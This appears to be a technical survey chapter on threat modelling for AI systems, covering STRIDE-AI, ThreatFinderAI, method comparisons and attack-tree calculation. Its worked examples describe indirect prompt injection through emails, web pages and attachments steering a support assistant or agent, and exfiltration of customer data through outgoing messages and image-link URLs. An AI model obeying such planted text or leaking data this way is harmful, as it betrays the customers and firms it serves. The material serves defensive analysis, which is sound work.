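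Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways a part could fail and the effects of each failure, such as how a faulty fuel pump could endanger a flight. It began in the military and spread to aerospace and car manufacturing. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) applied it to the data that machine-learning systems use, and *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022) extended it to models and to supporting material such as hardware designs.

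The people responsible for an asset first list what it is for and what it must never do. They then ask how it could fail to meet these requirements or do something nobody intended, and what users would notice. A security analyst matches each failure to one or more STRIDE threats. For example, developers use validation data to check a model during training, and stop training if the model's errors on these examples rise too far. An attacker who alters a few of the examples can create a false rise and end training early, which Mauri and Damiani classify as tampering and denial of service.

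The analyst identifies the threat by asking which security property the failure violates. Mauri and Damiani redefined the six properties for machine learning.

| Property | STRIDE threat | Meaning for a machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | Anyone can verify that an output came from the model |
| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorised outsiders cannot change or add to the information the model uses or produces |
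| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Authorization | Elevation of privilege | Only authorised people can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

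A precise definition of confidentiality for training data compares two models. One model, *F*, is trained on the training set *f*. The other, *F′*, is trained on *f* with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The training set is confidential if someone who watches *F* at work learns no more about *e* than someone who watches *F′*. A model that answers by looking up the most similar training example fails this test completely, because anyone who receives the model also receives the examples.

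Their mapping does not follow this definition. The row for labelled training data lists only authenticity and integrity, so an analyst who uses it will look for spoofing and tampering but not leaks. Leaks appear under other assets, such as the deployed model, whose row lists all six properties.

Starting from failures should help analysts find accidents, which STRIDE and the Intel method both tend to leave out. Mauri and Damiani list some, including raw data that does not represent the population and requirements that overlook a regulation. But these are hard to classify under STRIDE. Defective requirements end up as denial of service, where few security engineers would think to check for legal liability. The support assistant's invented refund policy does not fit any category well. Availability comes closest, but a made-up policy in fluent English is clearly different from random noise.

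The case study concerns Lightsource, a renewable-energy company that wanted to predict equipment failures at its solar plants. Sensors send readings to a device at each site, which signs them. Lightsource then adds labels and streams the data to an outside platform to train the model. False readings injected into this stream would lack the device's signature, so the analyst can rule out that attack. An attacker could still flip the labels on genuine readings, because Lightsource adds the labels after the device has signed. A general catalogue would list both attacks as data poisoning, and the analyst would have to know when the readings are signed to tell them apart.

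The ranking that followed was less useful. Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, which scores a threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the scores. Spoofing on the training stream scored 4.0, tampering with it 4.4 and tampering with the trained model 5.2, and all three counted as medium risk. Mauri and Damiani warn that DREAD is subjective and can give inconsistent results, and use it only for a quick first assessment.

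The main evidence for STRIDE-AI is this one application by its inventors. It shows that an expert can apply the method to a real architecture, but not whether anyone else would find the same threats. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents a different framework of the same name, with six phases and a web tool.

### ThreatFinderAI: seven steps

In STRIDE-AI, an expert does all the matching by hand. Researchers at the University of Zurich and the Swiss defence procurement office built ThreatFinderAI to automate it, and they describe the tool in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. The original version contains no language model and looks up threats in published catalogues, in seven steps.

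1. **Set an objective.** The user describes the system's business purpose and names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. **Draw the system.** The user draws a diagram in a web browser with 72 ready-made shapes for AI assets. Each shape carries a hidden label for its category, such as data, model or process. The drawing should include stages that other companies handle, such as the collection of data for a bought-in model.
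3. **Extract the assets.** The program reads the labels and lists the assets.
4. **Look up threats.** The program searches MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange (a guide to AI security) and a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The Zurich researchers linked all three by asset category and stage of development, so one search works for each.
5. **Filter.** The program highlights threats to the main asset. The user sifts the rest by stage, impact or asset and keeps the relevant ones.
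6. **Choose controls.** A second search finds controls for the same stage and type of asset.
7. **Estimate the remaining risk.** The user estimates how often something might still go wrong and what it would cost, and the program simulates the losses.

Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, in *ThreatFinderAI* (2024), demonstrate the steps on an assistant much like the shop's. It answers questions about products and bills, draws on a company knowledge base and customer forums, and sends prompts to a model that another company hosts. The presenter chooses confidentiality as the objective and the leak of personal data to the model's host as a key threat. The suggested control is to remove personal details from prompts before the prompts are sent.

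Steps 3 and 4 make ThreatFinderAI quick but also limit it. If a diagram contains a dataset, the program returns the threats that apply to datasets in general. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), proposes also recording what an attacker could do to that particular dataset, so that a program can rule out some attacks. In ThreatFinderAI, people have to rule them out in step 5.

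### The experiment on a healthcare platform

The Zurich researchers tested ThreatFinderAI on a platform that hospitals and researchers were developing to share clinical data and train models on it. Four experts first made a threat model by hand. Two worked in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, and they compiled their own list of threats from industry reports and academic papers. They found 44 threats to the platform. ThreatFinderAI's linked catalogues held 96 threats, including all of the experts' threats.

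Seven participants then received the platform's diagram, a description of it and a video tutorial. They placed the tool's labelled shapes on the diagram and chose which security properties mattered, and the program then listed the threats. Four participants, including a pharmacist, got lists that included every threat the experts had found. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* presents the seven as people without security knowledge. However, the bachelor's thesis behind the experiment, *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023), describes participant 3 as having professional experience in IT security.

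| Participant | Degree | Found all 44? | Threats listed | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data science | Yes | 1,668 | 55 |
| 2 | Data science | Yes | 901 | 70 |
| 3 | Software systems | Yes | 296 | 85 |
| 4 | Software systems | No | | 52.5 |
| 5 | Information systems | No | | 52.5 |
| 6 | Pharmacy | Yes | 1,232 | 75 |
| 7 | Law | No | | 45 |

Sharif's thesis explains why the result is less impressive than it sounds. The program attaches threats to six broad categories of asset, so it makes no difference where on the diagram a participant puts a shape. Anyone who placed at least one shape from each category, and did not filter too strictly, would get the whole catalogue of 96 threats, which included the experts' 44. A program that ignored the diagram and printed the catalogue would therefore have found all 44. Sharif deliberately did not tell the participants how the categories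 worked. Participant 4 missed threats by leaving confidentiality off the list of properties, a serious omission on a platform that holds medical data. Participant 7 used no shapes from the category for people.

The lists also run far beyond 96 entries, presumably because the program repeats a threat for each asset in its category. In the shortest complete list, Participant 3's, only about one entry in seven matched the experts' list. Participant 1, who placed every available shape, got 1,668 entries, and fewer than 3% of them matched. Sharif counts the rest as noise, though he accepts that the experts may have overlooked some real threats. He proposes smaller asset categories to reduce the noise, at the risk of losing relevant threats.

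So the experiment shows that people with little training can get a catalogue's contents out of the tool. It did not test whether they can tell which threats matter, which is the hard part of the second question, "What can go wrong?" Wäspi (2025) later added a language model to the tool in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, a master's thesis from the same group. The model proposes threats from the diagram and, in a separate step, checks whether they apply.

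After the task, the participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The tool's average score was 62.14, somewhat below the average of 68 that UXPA's *SUStisfied?* (2011) reports across almost 500 studies. Sharif argues that the true score is higher, because some participants contradicted themselves and others knew too little about AI. But leaving out the lawyer, who gave the lowest score, raises the average only to 65, and discounting unhappy users after the fact is a poor way to measure usability. A fairer defence is that everyone was new to the tool and the task was hard. UXPA reports that one difficult task lowers scores by 8% on average, and by almost 20% among less experienced users.

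### The law firm and its simulated losses

The Zurich researchers also used the tool with a legal advice company that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. At the time, an adviser read each case and an assistant filled in a template by hand. The company already kept its customer data with a cloud provider.

A cloud architect drew the proposed system, and the program found ten assets. The company chose confidentiality as its objective, which reduced the assets shown to four. For the most important, customer information, the OWASP catalogue listed six threats, and three remained after the architect removed those that arise only while a model is in development. One, theft from the cloud database, already existed without the model. The other two were personal data leaking through the prompt and sensitive or copyrighted text appearing in the finished letters. The tool's suggested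 controls led to a design that would remove names before building the prompt, log inputs and outputs, and have someone review each letter.

The list of three threats is short and usable, unlike the 1,668 entries in the experiment, but the narrowing left out prompt injection. The case files come from another company's service and go into the prompt, so text in a case file could carry instructions to the model, as a review could in the shop's assistant. The adviser's check may be enough protection, since the model only writes letters, but the shortlist did not lead the company to consider whether the check is enough.

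The last step put a price on what could still go wrong. For each risk, someone estimates the lowest and highest loss per event and the lowest and highest number of events, with a level of confidence in each range. The program turns the loss range into a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Most losses then fall towards the lower end of the range, and a few are very large. In the usual construction, the range [*a*, *b*] covers the middle 90% of losses, which gives

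μ = (ln *a* + ln *b*) / 2 and σ = (ln *b* − ln *a*) / (2 × 1.645).

For fines between 10,000 and 100,000 Swiss francs, the median fine is then about 31,600 francs and the average about 40,400. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting independent events. The program draws from both distributions 100,000 times and reports the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the resulting losses as its optimistic, expected and pessimistic figures.

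| Risk | Events in ten years (estimate) | Loss per event, francs (estimate) | Optimistic | Expected | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

Every input in the table is an expert's guess. The Zurich researchers acknowledge that nobody can prove the estimates correct, because there is too little data on AI risks. Running the simulation 100,000 times reduces the random error in the calculation but doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

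The simulation's results do not match the experts' guesses either. Losing customers five times at the highest estimated cost would come to 2.5 million francs, yet one in five simulated results is above 2.67 million. The expected total for fines is more than three times the average fine, although the experts allowed for two fines at most. The program seems to have used more events than the experts estimated. The Zurich researchers also call the results annualised, although the estimates cover ten years. If the figures really are annual, the mismatch is much larger.

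Losing customers remains the firm's largest risk because its inputs are the largest, but the firm should not budget from these amounts. The ranking was enough to support one sensible idea from the exercise, which was to let clients choose between a cheaper, partly automated service and a fully human one.

### Three methods on one company's system

Independent comparisons of these methods are rare. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, searched the literature in June 2025 and found 337 candidate papers, of which eight described suitable methods. By their count, six of the eight relied on a case study, one on a proof of concept and one on a usability study. Only the two papers about ThreatFinderAI came with a tool.

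The researchers applied three of the methods to a system at a small German software company. The system reads customers' emails and attachments, produces market reports, and uses language models hosted by Microsoft. Its data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, for which STRIDE per element would give 166 candidate threats. The researchers compared the methods only on four processes that use the models and on the data flows into and out of those processes.

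The first method, a framework for AI sold as a service, uses STRIDE to list the threats to each group of assets. The second, ADMIn, sorts attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. The third is ThreatFinderAI. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues then checked which categories of the 2025 OWASP list for language models each method covered.

| OWASP category (2025 edition) | AI-as-a-service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
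|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
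| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each covered four of the nine categories that applied, and the AI-as-a-service framework covered three. All three missed the same five. A method counted as covering a category if it produced even one threat of that kind. Nobody attacked the system to check whether the threats were real. The researchers assigned the threats to categories themselves and did not count unclear matches.

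Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven questions, including the one about the effort of regular use, and every method scored lowest on threats that involve people. The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information as the most valuable threats. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services on its own. Finding threats that developers would otherwise miss may be the best reason for a company without security specialists to use any of the three methods.

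The ratings are weaker evidence than the coverage table. The developers had read a report on the three methods but had not used them, so their scores for effort are predictions. The seven people who used ThreatFinderAI in the healthcare experiment found it harder to use than average software. The report also included each method's results against the OWASP list, so the developers' low marks for threats that involve people do not independently confirm the researchers' scoring. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe the ratings as initial perceptions and point out that the whole comparison is based on one system.

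### Where the gaps are

The gaps matter more under OWASP's August 2026 list, because excessive agency has risen into its top four alongside supply chain risks.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attribute the supply chain gap to the drawings and catalogues, which have no elements for things like outside software libraries. This omission is a problem for a company that rents its models. One of ADMIn's three groups of attacks covers the model, and it was of little use to developers who had not helped build theirs. The Intel method handles this better in principle, because its second step covers suppliers.

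Excessive agency is hard to see for a different reason. The older methods examine what a model is made of and what goes into it, but this risk depends on what the model can do. The shop could give its assistant the refund tool without changing the model's data, weights or prompts. The newer *ASTRIDE* (2025) therefore adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as unsafe use of tools. It appeared in December 2025, after Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had done their search, so their comparison does not show whether it makes excessive agency easier to identify.

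Adding a seventh category of attack will not help with people who trust the model too much. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to mark where a wrong answer could travel through a system and who is supposed to catch it. In the law firm's design, that person is the adviser, whose review is the last control before a letter goes out. None of the three methods would have led the firm to plan for the possibility that the adviser stops reading drafts closely after months of good ones.

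## What is an attack tree, and how is it calculated?

An adviser who stops reading drafts harms the law firm only if something else also goes wrong, such as a hidden instruction in a case file making the model write a damaging letter. The methods described so far mostly list such threats one at a time. An attack tree is a diagram that shows how they combine. It breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it and joins the steps with AND and OR.

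The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, the branches below it are subgoals, and the leaves are steps that the analyst does not break down further. The attacker needs only one child of an OR node but all the children of an AND node.

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), a magazine article for programmers, uses the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it opens easily later. These are alternatives, so an OR joins them. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires an AND because the thief must be listening and the owner must say the combination aloud.

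Schneier, a cryptographer, made the method popular, but he did not develop it alone. A patent he filed in December 1996 already describes trees with costs, times and probabilities on their nodes. *Attack Tree Origins*, a page by Amenaza, which sells attack tree software, points to an earlier paper that Schneier wrote with two employees of the US National Security Agency and a third government researcher. That paper credits a working group that the agency sponsored. *Foundations of Attack Trees*, a 2005 conference paper by Mauw and Oostdijk, traces the idea further back to fault trees, which engineers use to work out how failures of parts could combine to cause an accident. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) treats a fault tree as an attack tree in which the attacker is nature.

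### The rules

To calculate a tree, the analyst gives every leaf a value and works upwards, combining the values of the children at each node until the root has a value. The rule for combining them depends on the question the analyst wants to answer. Schneier's article covers whether an attack is possible and how much it costs, and *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) lists most of the other questions.

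| Question | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Is an attack possible? | Yes, if any child is possible | Yes, if all children are possible |
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Smallest child | Sum of the children |
| How long does the fastest attack take, one step after another? | Smallest child | Sum of the children |
| How long does it take if steps can overlap? | Smallest child | Largest child |
| How much skill does the easiest attack need? | Smallest child | Largest child |
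| How likely is the likeliest single attack? | Largest child | Product of the children |
| How likely is it that at least one attack works? | 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)… | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … |

The last row holds only if the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one does not change the chance of another succeeding. An OR node fails only when every child fails, so its chance of success is one minus the product of the children's chances of failure.

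### A tree for the support assistant

Suppose the shop's support assistant can now read customers' emails, open web pages, look up customer records and send messages. An attacker who wants the records but cannot log in must plant text that steers the assistant and then get the data out. The tree below has one branch for each of these two steps. All its numbers are invented.

- Customer records leave the company (AND)
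  - An outsider's text steers the assistant (OR)
    - by email: chance 0.5, cost 10
    - by web page: chance 0.2, cost 40
  - Data gets out (OR)
    - by outgoing message: chance 0.6, cost 5
    - by image link: chance 0.5, cost 20

An image link leaks data when the assistant writes customers' details into the web address of a picture on the attacker's server. When the program that displays the reply requests the picture, it sends the details to that server.

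The chances work out as follows:

- Steering: 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6
- Data getting out: 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8
- Root: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The cheapest attack costs 10 for the email plus 5 for the message, which makes 15.

Schneier recommends playing "what if" games with such a tree. If the shop blocks outgoing messages, only the image link is left on the second branch. The probability at the root falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the cost of the cheapest attack rises to 10 + 20 = 30. Repeating the calculation for each of the other leaves gives this comparison.

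| What the shop blocks | Chance at the root | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 15 |
| Steering by email | 0.16 | 45 |
| Steering by web page | 0.40 | 15 |
| Outgoing messages | 0.30 | 30 |
| Image links | 0.36 | 15 |

Blocking image links or web pages leaves the cheapest attack at 15, because it removes only a more expensive option. Stopping hostile emails would help most, but the assistant's job is to read email, and prompt injection has no reliable fix. Blocking outgoing messages is therefore the shop's most useful practical option. The tree does not include what each control costs the shop, so someone has to judge that separately.

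A control on one attack can raise the attacker's minimum cost only to that of the next cheapest attack. In the safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is bribing someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Paying that person more might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then cost $60,000, presumably for hired thugs.

The cost is also calculated for an attacker who takes the cheapest route, whereas the 0.48 chance is for one who tries every route. An attacker who makes a single attempt by the route most likely to succeed, email and then outgoing message, has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 chance of success. Blocking outgoing messages lowers this attacker's chance only to 0.25.

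### What a tree means

Schneier did not formally define what an attack tree represents, and according to Mantel and Probst (2019), researchers criticised this ambiguity until later papers resolved it. Mauw and Oostdijk define a tree as representing a set of attacks, each of which is a collection of leaves. The support assistant's tree represents four attacks: email and message; email and image link; web page and message; and web page and image link. The branches between the root and the leaves only help people to think. Two analysts who group the steps differently have therefore drawn equivalent trees if their lists of attacks match.

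Working upwards is legitimate if it gives the same answer at the root as going through the list of attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk show that the two answers match if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as it does for cost: *x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*).

Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defending against every attack as an example of a value that fails the test. Suppose the shop pays 3 to secure each way in and 2 to close each way out. Working up the tree, with a sum at each OR and the smaller figure at the AND, gives 4, the price of closing both ways out. Adding up the cheapest defence against each of the four attacks gives 8, because it counts each exit twice. Mauw and Oostdijk conclude that the value does not fit their definition. The shop should budget 4, so a mismatch is a reason to check both calculations closely, not proof that the tree is wrong.

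The chance that at least one attack works has the same problem. The four attacks have chances of 0.30, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.10. Combining these as if the attacks were independent gives 0.58, but the correct figure is 0.48, because two of the attacks need the same email and two need the same message. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026), a study of a water treatment plant, combines whole attack paths in this way and finds that several network devices reached by many paths are almost certain to be compromised. This method overestimates the chance when paths share steps, as paths through one network usually do.

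### Defences that attackers can defeat

Removing a leaf to represent a control assumes the control is perfect. In *Attack–Defense Trees* (2012), Kordy, Mauw and colleagues let the analyst draw defences as nodes, with further attacks on those defences below them. In their data centre example, strong passwords protect against guessing, but people then write them down or reuse them elsewhere. A guard protects the building, but an intruder can bribe or overpower the guard or steal their keys.

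The law firm's adviser would be a defence node of this kind, as would a shop employee who approves each outgoing message. Suppose the attacker has a 0.25 chance of getting a message past that employee. The probability of success drops to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for the message route, 0.575 for the second branch and about 0.35 for the root. The root's value is then closer to its value with a complete block (0.30) than with no control (0.48). If disguising the message costs the attacker 8, the cheapest attack costs 10 + 5 + 8 = 23.

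### Where the arithmetic fails

**Shared steps.** Suppose instead that the attacker's only way in is a stolen staff password, and the chance of stealing it is 0.5. The password lets them both feed text to the assistant and copy out the results, so it appears under both branches of the AND. Multiplying the branches gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But a single theft completes both branches, so the true chance is 0.5.

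The error is smaller when there are other routes. If the analyst adds the password to both branches of the original tree, the rules give 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The correct method considers the cases with and without the password separately. The attack is certain to succeed with the password and has a 0.48 chance without it, as before, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.74.

The usual rules can also give the wrong cost. In an example from Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, an intruder must pass a turnstile and a locked door. They can distract the guard for $30 and sneak through the door behind an employee for $80, or forge a badge for $100 that works at both. The usual rules count the badge's full cost at each point, so the cheaper option is the other one both times, for a total of $110. The forged badge alone gets the intruder in for $100.

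The fix is to list the successful combinations of steps and count each shared step once, which can take very long for large trees. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though their own is usually fast enough in practice.

**Missing branches.** The support assistant can open web pages, so it can also send data out by requesting a page whose address contains a customer's details. The tree above has no leaf for that. Adding one with a chance of 0.9 raises the root from 0.48 to 0.59, and blocking outgoing messages then lowers it only to 0.57. Omitting the branch therefore makes the system look safer than it is and the control look far more useful.

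Schneier admits that analysts may forget an attack, and suggests passing the tree to other people, perhaps over several months. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, criticise the lack of guidance on how to break down a goal, and point out that trees have no explicit place for assets or vulnerabilities. They also found nodes of very different kinds in published trees, including "Database" and "Unavailable Network". Only something that may or may not happen can have a probability, so analysts cannot assign one to "Database".

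Errors in the guessed values can change which control looks best even when they barely change the root. If the true chances of steering the assistant are 0.3 by email and 0.4 by web page, the root probability falls only from 0.48 to 0.46. But blocking outgoing messages would now lower it to 0.29 and stopping hostile emails to 0.32, whereas the original guesses favoured stopping hostile emails by a wide margin. A guess can also leave unclear whether it covers one attempt or several. If 0.5 is the chance that one email works, an attacker who sends three has a 0.875 chance that at least one works, provided the attempts are independent.

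Analysts often base their probabilities on existing numbers instead of guessing. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) divides a flaw's severity score by ten, so 8.8 becomes a probability of 0.88. But severity also reflects how much damage a flaw allows, which has nothing to do with how often an attack succeeds. The water plant study uses published estimates of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw anywhere in the world, which is not the probability at that plant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that collecting enough expert estimates to fill in a tree may be impossible. It proposes asking experts for one probability for each type of step: that the attacker succeeds every time that type of step is needed. In *ThreatForest* (2026), language models write the trees and ordinary code calculates the probabilities, but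 as with the law firm's losses, exact arithmetic does not make the inputs more accurate.

An ordinary AND ignores the order of its steps. In a pickpocketing example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, the thief walks beside the victim, and then a traffic accident distracts the victim. If the accident comes first, the attempt fails. Some trees therefore have a sequential AND, whose children must succeed from left to right. The support assistant's tree needs one too, because the data can leave only after the planted text has taken effect. The 0.6 for outgoing messages must therefore be the chance that this step succeeds once the assistant is already following the attacker's instructions. Testing how often the mail filter stops ordinary messages would not measure this. In 2022 Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left the efficient calculation of trees with both ordered and shared steps as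 an open problem.

### STRIDE threats inside a tree

STRIDE can supply some of the guidance that Oliveira and colleagues found missing. In *STRIDESEA*, Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues (2025) combined STRIDE with attack trees to analyse a real online system that stores vaccination records. They drew its data flow diagram in Microsoft's free Threat Modeling Tool, which generated 102 threats, and they discarded one as out of scope. They then built trees for five kinds of data, with the compromise of that data at the root and the relevant STRIDE categories directly below it. The tool had found 31 threats to the immunization records, too many for a manageable tree, but only five were tampering. Grouping threats by category lets an analyst work through one short list at a time and ask how an attacker would carry out each threat.

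Jawad and colleagues rated each leaf as low, moderate or high, converted the ratings to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and applied the rules for independent steps. Tampering with the immunization records came to 0.88, mainly because SQL injection scored 0.81. Spoofing came to 0.34 and denial of service to 0.99.

They warn that 0.88 serves only to compare branches and does not mean an 88% chance. Changing the scale can change the order of the branches, although they say that other reasonable values, such as 0.25 for low and 0.75 for high, would not. For example, four low-rated alternatives under an OR come to 0.34 on the original scale, below a single moderate step at 0.5, but to 0.68 on the other scale, above that step.

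The next step brings in the damage. Using a risk method from NASA, Jawad and colleagues scored each attack as

criticality = likelihood × sum of (impact on each objective × weight of that objective).

SQL injection has a likelihood of 0.81 and would partly compromise two objectives, each with a weight of 0.29. Its score is 0.81 × (0.5 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.29) = 0.23, the highest among the tampering attacks. Altering stored health data has a likelihood of only 0.1 but scores 0.07 because it would fully compromise three objectives.

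Two of the published scores appear to be swapped. The formula gives 0.03 for tampering with records in transit and 0.11 for overlapping data in memory, but the paper prints them the other way round. This affects the ranking of controls against tampering. Jawad and colleagues rate cryptography as the most effective, at 0.21, ahead of checking untrusted input, at 0.19. With the two scores corrected, cryptography falls to 0.14 and input checking comes first. Their advice still stands because they recommend both controls, and they circulated the paper as a draft for feedback. But a reader couldn't detect the error from the final ranking alone.

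The STRIDE branches must also not overlap, and Jawad and colleagues tell analysts to make sure that no attack scenario falls under two categories. The attack on the support assistant falls under two, because the planted email tampers with the model's input and the leak is information disclosure. If the analyst files these steps under separate STRIDE branches, the OR above them will treat either one as enough, although the attacker needs both. The analyst has to put the whole attack under information disclosure, where the harm occurs, and join the two steps with an AND.

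## How is an attack tree built for an AI agent?

Researchers at KU Leuven and four other institutions adapted *MATRA* from NIST's guide to risk assessment. The method has four stages: analysing the system, rating the possible harms, building the trees and scoring the risks. Each tree puts the objectives that an attack needs directly below the harm, which avoids overlapping STRIDE branches. The worked example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages.

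### From the diagram to the harms

The researchers imagine a developer who runs a small online booking platform alone. The developer instructs the agent through Telegram, a messaging app, and lets it read and answer customers' support emails. The agent can also run commands that reach the platform's live database of customers, bookings and invoices. The researchers take the agent's abilities and settings from OpenClaw's documentation.

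In the first stage, the analyst draws a data flow diagram of the software and then uses it to list the assets, which is the order Shostack recommends. The OpenClaw diagram yields seven assets: the access keys, the messaging accounts, the files in the agent's workspace, its conversation history and memory, the agent application, the database, and the customers. The customers are included because the agent writes to them in the developer's name, so somebody who controlled the agent could trick them into revealing their passwords.

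In the second stage the analyst lists possible attackers and keeps only those with a motive and a way in. The researchers keep a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, and an outsider who plants text on web pages. They also include accidents, which they think belong in the analysis of any agent that acts without asking first.

The person responsible for the system then rates how badly the business would suffer if each of these compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. Low means limited losses and an easy recovery, Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort, and High means major disruption from which the business might never recover. The ratings lead to nine impact scenarios, such as the theft of customers' personal details and booking records. All of them rate High except tampering with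 the agent's long-term memory.

### The four levels of the tree

Each scenario becomes the root of a tree with three further levels below it.

| Level | What it holds | In the tree for stolen customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The harm to the business | Customers' details leave the company |
| Objective | What must happen for the harm to occur, joined by AND | Someone steers the agent; the data gets out |
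| Technique | A general method for reaching an objective, joined by OR | Indirect prompt injection; sending data with one of the agent's tools |
| Vector | A concrete route for the technique in this system, joined by OR | A support email that carries instructions; an outgoing email that carries data |

The attacker's objectives depend on which security property is under attack. To corrupt data, an attacker must steer the agent into an action it should not take. To make the platform unavailable, the attacker must get the agent to use up the database's capacity.

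The analyst takes techniques from published catalogues, including those of OWASP and MITRE, and searches the diagram for places where each technique could work. The resulting vectors are specific enough for a developer to act on. For example, "indirect prompt injection" becomes "instructions hidden in an attachment to a support email", which identifies one input of one program. The analyst leaves out routes that the system does not have.

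### Scoring a route

Each vector gets two ratings, and the method's lookup tables turn them into a risk score. The tables are easier to follow if Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

1. Capability fit compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires. It is High if the attacker has at least that skill, Moderate if the attacker falls one level short, and Low if the attacker falls two levels short.
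2. Residual likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the controls already in place. If no control applies, it is High.
3. The two ratings together give the vector's likelihood. A sum of 5 or 6 makes it High, 4 makes it Moderate, and 2 or 3 makes it Low.
4. Within each objective, the analyst takes the highest likelihood, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. Across the objectives, the analyst takes the lowest of those values, because the attack needs every objective.
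5. Risk is that likelihood multiplied by the impact. A score of 1 is Very Low, 2 is Low, 3 or 4 is Moderate, 6 is High and 9 is Very High.

Suppose a customer with Low capability tries a route that needs Moderate skill. The capability fit is Moderate (2). Without a control, the residual likelihood is High (3), so the sum is 5 and the route's rating is High. A good control would lower the residual likelihood to Low (1), the sum to 3 and the rating to Low.

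### What the scoring rule measures

The rule in step 4 also works on numbers, so it can score the support assistant's tree from the previous section. The best way to steer the assistant is email, at 0.5, and the best way to get the data out is an outgoing message, at 0.6. The tree's score is the lower of the two, 0.5. If the shop blocks outgoing messages, the best way to get the data out becomes the image link, also at 0.5, so the score doesn't change.

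| What the shop blocks | Chance that at least one attack works | Highest, then lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Steering by email | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Outgoing messages | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Image links | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Outgoing messages and image links | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how hard the most difficult step is on the attacker's easiest route. It uses the rule for finding the skill needed by the easiest attack, but inverted, because likelihood is high where difficulty is low. Stopping hostile emails is the only single control here that changes the score, since email is the bottleneck. Closing one of two similar exits does not change the score, although it cuts the chance of a successful attack by more than a third.

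The rule is a reasonable choice for ratings in words, because an analyst can tell that High is above Moderate but can't multiply the two without inventing numbers. It doesn't assume that steps are independent, and it gives the right answer in the earlier example, where one stolen password completed both branches. It suits an early ranking of many scenarios. A shop deciding whether a partial control is worth its price needs the probability instead, if it has figures it trusts.

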